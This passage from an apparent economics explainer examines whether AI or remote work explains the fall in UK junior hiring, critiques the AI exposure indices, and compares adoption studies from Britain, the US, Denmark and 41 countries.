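Britain is the only country where both effects remained when estimated together, at −0.92 for AI and −1.28 for remote work in the occupation-level hiring data. The standard errors on these estimates rely partly on variation between only four UK nations, so they may be too small. At firm level, which is closer to Klein Teeselink's main estimate, the British AI effect was only −0.16, compared with −2.58 for remote work.

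Lambert and Schindler's best evidence comes from comparing firms that advertised any remote or hybrid job in 2021–22 with firms that did not, after matching them on both exposures. The junior share of hires fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms offering remote work. But firms that were quick to offer remote work may also have been quick to adopt AI, and Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of AI adoption to check this.

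### What the timing can settle

Britain moved to home working in 2020, but the steep fall in junior hiring came later. Lambert and Schindler date it to late 2022 and suggest that firms adjusted their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming dates the decline in the same graph to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Because these dates differ by most of a year, the graph is little help in choosing between the causes. Job adverts better support the remote-work explanation, because in the occupation-level data the relative decline in low-experience adverts began around 2020.

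Klein Teeselink's data begin in 2021, after the move to home working, so his baseline already includes any effect on hiring that was complete by then. Remote work could bias his estimate only through a delayed effect that arrived after November 2022. Lambert and Schindler measure from 2017–19, so some of the remote-work effect they found may not be relevant to his result. In the US, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out occupations suited to remote work.

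Remote work is still the most serious rival explanation for the fall in junior roles, because it has a plausible mechanism and fits the wage split. Adding remote-work exposure to Klein Teeselink's regressions would test this explanation.

### The official employment figures

The employment figures come from Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, which does not mention Klein Teeselink's study. Serôdio used data up to March 2026 from the Annual Population Survey, a large household survey by the Office for National Statistics. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown between 1.7% and 6.1% faster in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 10th, depending on the exposure measure.

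A gap that small is hard to detect with this survey. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, warns that the survey's annual estimates for detailed occupations are too uncertain to show many real changes, and relies on employer surveys and job adverts instead. Pooling hundreds of occupations, as Serôdio does, cancels some of the noise. According to the news site TechRound, his April 2026 report covered 412 occupations and found no meaningful difference between exposed and less exposed jobs. The survey is therefore good evidence against a collapse in exposed work, but weaker evidence that such work is growing faster than other work.

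AI could have harmed exposed occupations even if they grew faster than others. Serôdio found that they were already growing faster before ChatGPT's release. If their lead then fell from, say, three percentage points a year to one, they would still be growing faster, but a difference-in-differences estimate would correctly show a relative slowdown of two points. Serôdio accepts that his figures can't isolate AI's effect.

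Employment has also fallen in the comparison group, jobs with low exposure to AI. Almost all of the recent fall came from building trades, factory work, warehousing and delivery. Serôdio blames planning restrictions and high costs, and notes that detailed planning approvals in England are down by about 37% since 2019. A slump in construction, like the job losses in hospitality, could hide damage from AI because it lowers employment in the comparison group.

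### Youth jobs, wage floors and regulation

Serôdio reports that employment among 16- to 24-year-olds fell most steeply in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he describes as the sectors least exposed to AI. Hospitality's large share of recent job losses, noted earlier, supports part of this, but he gives no figures by sector. Communications also seems misclassified, since Dwan-O'Reilly ranks information and communication among the most exposed sectors. Official statistics often combine transport and communications into one group that includes computer programming. If Serôdio used that grouping, some of the losses he describes as low-exposure could be junior programming jobs.

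Serôdio blames youth minimum wages and employment protections that make it costlier to risk hiring a new worker. Between April 2021 and April 2025, the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds rose 52%, from £6.56 to £10.00 an hour, while the main adult rate rose 37%, from £8.91 to £12.21. He does not estimate how many jobs were lost as a result.

Minimum wages and employment regulation may well affect youth unemployment, but they don't explain well the gap Klein Teeselink finds between more and less AI-exposed work. Minimum wages mostly affect shops, pubs and restaurants, where AI exposure is low, so job losses there would narrow the gap. Timing also counts against regulation, because the largest recent change, the Employment Rights Act, became law only in December 2025.

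For office jobs, Serôdio also cites the cost of living in London as a possible cause. The city's net gain of 18- to 29-year-olds from the rest of the UK fell from about 33,000 in 2019 to 24,000 in 2024. But if a shortage of young applicants were the main problem, firms should have offered juniors more money, whereas advertised pay for exposed occupations reportedly fell.

### Can both sets of figures be right?

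Hiring can fall while employment grows. An occupation with 1,000 workers that loses 150 a year and hires 200 grows by 5%. If it cuts hiring to 170, it still grows by 2%. Serôdio's April report itself found fewer adverts in some exposed roles alongside stable employment, according to Workplace Insight's *AI has yet to have any significant impact on UK employment levels*.

Job adverts and employment can also diverge for long periods without AI causing it. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that in 2025 UK adverts were at 0.98 times their 2012 level in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, and 2.27 times in the least exposed quarter. Yet Serôdio finds that highly exposed occupations accounted for much of Britain's employment growth over the past two decades. Employers may have moved more of their low-exposure vacancies online.

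This doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Klein Teeselink measured employment as well as hiring. Age could account for more of the difference. If juniors make up 30% of an occupation, a 10% fall in juniors and a 10% rise in seniors still increase total employment by 4%. Workers who move between firms, such as from Ledger to the invented roofing firm Ridge, also affect firm-level estimates without changing an occupation's total.

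The remaining difference may come from the data. LinkedIn covers office workers much better than manual ones, which distorts the measured exposure of firms. Ridge, with 80 roofers and 20 clerks, has a true exposure of 0.1. If every clerk has a profile but only ten roofers do, its measured exposure is 0.33. Firm fixed effects remove a constant undercount of Ridge's staff, but they don't correct its exposure score. They also don't help if young office workers become slower to update their profiles, which would look like a fall in junior employment.

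Lambert and Schindler also found that junior hiring fell, but their hiring data, like Klein Teeselink's, come mainly from LinkedIn, so their result is not an independent check on that source. Their supplier provides weights to correct for uneven coverage, but they used raw counts for the occupation-level hiring estimates. The tax authority's payroll records would avoid the coverage problem, but they don't include occupations, so a researcher would need to link them to occupation data from another source before scoring each firm's exposure to AI.

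## Do the exposure scores measure what AI does to jobs?

Better controls would not fix Klein Teeselink's estimates if the AI exposure scores were wrong. The scores are based on whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, the same test used in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues. Henseke, Davies and colleagues built a British alternative in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025). In a 2026 revision, they say Klein Teeselink used the version of the Eloundou index rated by a language model.

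### Scoring an occupation

Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Human annotators and the OpenAI model GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into three groups. In the first, a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. In the second, it could do so only with extra software built around it. The third group is unexposed. By convention, a task in the second group counts for half:

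$$e_o = \frac{N_1 + 0.5\,N_2}{N}$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of tasks in the first two groups, and $N$ is the total. Suppose the accountants at Ledger, the invented accountancy firm, have ten tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for five of them, such as drafting audit reports. Halving the time for four more, such as reconciling accounts, would also take software that connects the model to the firm's records. The last task, counting stock in a warehouse, is in neither group. The score is (5 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7. It would be 0.5 if the second group counted for nothing and 0.9 if it counted in full.

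### Where the scores can go wrong

American task descriptions fit some British jobs badly. O*NET has one entry for lawyers, while Britain divides the work between solicitors, who mostly advise and draft, and barristers, who argue in court. But the overall mismatch is probably modest. The British index has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the American one, and some of the difference comes from their different definitions of exposure.

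The ratings also date from 2023, and the models have improved a great deal since. Klein Teeselink told Singh that he no longer writes code, only checks it, and may not need a research assistant for coding. The ratings are based only on whether AI halves the time a task takes, so they can't distinguish AI that writes all the code from AI that gives modest help.

If every score rose by the same amount, the estimate would not change, because the regression uses only differences between scores. A change in the ranking would matter more. Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute have built another index, which scores jobs by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs*, the next wave of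 AI may affect a very different part of the workforce. Ratings from 2023 are recent enough for an estimate that ends in May 2024, but they are a poor guide to 2026. Newer ratings, however, may partly record which jobs already use AI, because the models that produce them were trained on text about that use.

Raters disagree more about how exposed jobs are than about which jobs are most exposed. For the revision, Henseke and colleagues had nine language models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The models ranked them similarly, with a median correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

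This is a problem for the 4.5% headline, which compares a score of 0 with a score of 1. Suppose a stricter rater halves every score, so Ledger's exposure falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of Ridge, the invented roofing firm, falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Their growth still differs by 2 percentage points, but the estimate for a full unit of exposure doubles from −4 to −8 percentage points. The effect per standard deviation stays the same because the standard deviation halves too. The reported 0.4% fall in junior roles per standard deviation is therefore safer than the 5.8% fall for a full unit of exposure.

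The index also gives a trainee accountant and a partner the same score, even if the trainee does the drafting and the partner wins the clients. This is a concern because Klein Teeselink's main result is about juniors. Henseke and colleagues can compare workers within an occupation, because they score each worker on the tasks that worker reports. Across all jobs, people in their thirties, forties and fifties rank seven to eight percentile points higher in exposure than people in their twenties. Within the same detailed occupation, the age difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Age is only a rough guide to seniority, and the survey's activities cover about a third of working hours, but the result gives no sign that juniors' exposure is far from their occupation's average.

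### What errors in the scores do to the estimate

Random error pulls the estimate towards zero, because some of the firms with high scores are not really more exposed than the others. In the simplest case:

$$b = \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(E) + \operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

Random error in the exposure scores shrinks the estimated effect toward zero. Henseke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the variation in a single model's ratings reflected agreed-upon differences between jobs, meaning differences that the other models' ratings also showed. If the same were true of the scores in Klein Teeselink's regression, a true effect of −6% would appear as −4.5%. The shrinkage may be smaller, because averaging many tasks into one score should cancel some of the error.

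Systematic errors in the scores can make the estimated effect too small or too large. The correct scores for Ledger and Ridge, 0.6 and 0.1, give an estimate of −4. If raters overrate office work and score Ledger at 0.9, the estimate shrinks to −2 ÷ 0.8 = −2.5. If they underrate it and score Ledger at 0.35, the estimate grows to −2 ÷ 0.25 = −8. Raters may also give high scores to any job done at a computer, whether or not AI can do the work. If such jobs declined for a reason unrelated to AI, the regression will return a negative estimate even if AI had no effect.

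Using several models doesn't solve this, because they were trained on many of the same texts about which jobs AI threatens. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure a bias that all nine models share. Their index agrees as closely with Eloundou's human ratings as with those from GPT-4, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The British index and its revision

Henseke and colleagues' Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) uses the Skills and Employment Surveys, in which British workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities in their own jobs. The researchers used language models to estimate, for each activity in each of 25 occupation groups, how likely AI was to save at least 25% of the time compared with existing tools. Raising the time-saving threshold to 50% cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but barely changed the ranking of jobs.

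The August 2025 version of *Nine Raters, One Index*, which had a different title, estimated that online vacancies in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. This appeared to support Klein Teeselink's findings, using a different exposure index and official counts of job adverts. The revision drops the figure from its abstract and makes the AI explanation harder to defend.

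The raw decline remains, with new adverts 8.4% lower for every thirty percentile points of exposure from 2023 to mid-2025. Thirty points is roughly one standard deviation of a percentile ranking, so this is about twice the 3.9% fall that the UK government's summary reports from Klein Teeselink's paper. When Henseke and colleagues extend the period to mid-2026, the average gap shrinks only a little, which implies that the gap in the final year was still about half its earlier size. This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement that postings in Klein Teeselink's data had recovered after around 20 months.

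The revised paper also includes data back to 2017, and the parallel trends assumption fails over that longer period. Employers advertised relatively more jobs in exposed occupations in 2017–19, but that difference had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020. Klein Teeselink's data begin in 2021, so they don't show this change.

The decline disappeared when Henseke and colleagues controlled for the share of each occupation's full-time staff who mainly worked from home. The gap in new adverts between occupations at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure went from about −13% to about +10%, and the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores from seven of the nine models gave a significantly positive estimate, and scores from the other two gave roughly zero. This is not good evidence that AI increased hiring, because exposure and home working have a correlation of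 0.82, so small disagreements between raters can change the estimate. Henseke and colleagues did not re-run Klein Teeselink's regressions, but if he used a single set of ratings, a remote-work control could make his estimate just as sensitive to the choice of ratings.

The pay results depend much less on which model rated exposure. With every model's scores, the same difference in exposure is associated with hourly pay about 2% lower in 2023–26 than in 2022. However, the pay advantage of exposed occupations began shrinking before the pandemic. The decline later paused, then resumed in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

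### Exposure without use

Exposure scores predict who uses AI. In the most exposed fifth of British jobs, the share of workers who reported using it rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in early 2024, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. In the least exposed fifth, the share stayed below 10%. When Henseke and colleagues account for other workplace technology, the link between exposure and use shrinks by about a third, so the scores partly measure digital work in general.

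Even in highly exposed jobs, more than half of workers were not using AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, address this gap between exposure and use by combining estimates of what AI models could do and data on what people use them for. Klein Teeselink's coefficient averages over exposed firms that use AI and exposed firms that don't. Suppose adoption is 40 percentage points more common at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, and AI affects employment only where firms adopt it. The 4.5% fall would then imply a fall of about 11% at adopters (4.5 ÷ 0.4). That calculation fails if firms change employment in response to AI before they use it.

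Klein Teeselink suggested in May 2026 that the UK result could reflect uncertainty. Suppose a trainee costs a firm £10,000 in the first year and returns £16,000 later, provided the work still exists. If the firm sees a 10% chance that AI will take over the work, its expected gain is £4,400. At 40%, it expects to lose £400, so it stops hiring trainees even though it hasn't automated anything. AI would still be the cause of the decline in hiring. But the decline should also appear at exposed firms that have not adopted AI, and probably more in permanent posts than in temporary ones.

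Executives' accounts fit this explanation better than completed automation. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the UK, the US, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But few executives would notice a change of a few tenths of a percent, so the survey can't rule out an effect as small as the UK estimate implies for a typical firm.

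### Which tasks AI can do

AI can have opposite effects on two occupations with the same exposure score. In Klein Teeselink's 39-country study with Daniel Carey, the effect on jobs depended on which tasks were exposed as well as how many. He told Singh that if AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, so pay should fall. If it takes over the easy parts, the job gets harder and fewer people qualify, so pay should rise. He and Carey found early evidence of this. Salaries rose in jobs where the exposed tasks needed little expertise, relative to jobs with as many exposed tasks that needed a lot.

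A single coefficient averages over such differences. If pay rises by 3% in one occupation and falls by 5% in another with the same score, the average is −1%, which describes neither occupation. The distinction may also help explain the losses among juniors, who often do the easier tasks in a profession.

AI's effect on employment also depends on how much customer demand grows when prices fall, which exposure scores don't measure. Klein Teeselink gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten reports a year. If AI halves the work per report and competition halves the price, demand might rise to 25 reports. These would take as much labour as 12.5 reports did before, so employment would grow. If demand rose to only 15 reports, employment would shrink.

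### Firms that adopt AI

Bharat Chandar and Klein Teeselink study adoption more directly in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026). Chandar, of Stanford University, also co-wrote the American payroll study. The two economists used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI.

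Comparing adopters directly with other firms would be misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt. Suppose that without AI, adopters would have grown by 5% and other firms by 2%. If AI cuts adopters' employment growth by one percentage point, they still grow by 4%, compared with 2% at other firms, and AI appears to have created jobs. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, so adopters could plausibly have grown faster anyway. Detecting adoption from job adverts adds to the problem, because a firm that gives its staff chatbots and freezes hiring posts no adverts and may count as a non-adopter.

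Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. They used an "instrumented" event study, which relies on a source of adoption outside the affiliate's control. The natural candidate is adoption by the parent company. If a bank's New York headquarters adopts AI, its London office may have to follow whether or not that office is growing. This approach works only if the parent's decision affects the London office through AI alone. A parent that adopts AI while expanding abroad, or while moving junior work to one location, would still bias the result.

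Senior employment rose by 6.7% at companies that adopted AI and junior employment fell by 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points, and Britain was among the countries where this happened. King's College London's *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally* describes seniors as gaining at the expense of juniors. The paper's abstract is more cautious, attributing the falling junior share mainly to senior growth and treating the evidence for higher total employment as only suggestive.

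The new results match the UK study in the shift away from juniors, but not in the 4.5% fall in total employment. The size of the conflict depends on the share of jobs that count as junior. If half of an adopter's staff are junior, the two percentages imply that total employment grows by about 1.9%. If 78% are, as the UK figures seem to imply, it falls by about 0.9%, which is still much less than 4.5%.

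Competition between firms could account for some of the rest. Suppose Ledger adopts AI and grows from 100 to 104 staff, partly by winning clients from a rival accountancy firm that does not adopt AI and shrinks from 100 to 93. Total employment at the two exposed firms falls by 1.5%, even though the adopter grew. A similar pattern would appear if exposed firms were only waiting to see what AI would do, or if the cause were unrelated to AI. The UK estimate would be wrong if the cause were unrelated to AI.

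Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also used job adverts to identify adopters in the US, counting firms that advertised for staff to implement generative AI. Their résumé data cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment changed little. This result is closer to the original UK finding than to the 41-country one, but the firms chose to adopt, so the selection problem remains.

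### The Danish evidence

Denmark has better data on adoption because firms there report in official surveys whether they use AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly payroll records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm with its own earlier trend because adopters were already larger and employed more people in exposed occupations. Relative to non-adopters, adopters were 6% below their earlier trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025.

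The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Firm size may be one reason the results differ from those for multinational affiliates, which usually belong to much larger companies. The decline was also concentrated in exposed occupations, at 25% below trend compared with 7% in others. This is some of the best evidence that exposure scores identify the jobs AI affects, at least in firms that use it.

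But adoption explains only part of the decline in exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and concluded that adoption is not the main cause of declines in early-career employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the employment lost in Denmark's exposed industries to adoption. A comparison based on exposure, like Klein Teeselink's, would count the other three-quarters as an effect of AI too. Some of that loss could be, if firms that had not adopted AI held off hiring or lost customers to firms that had.
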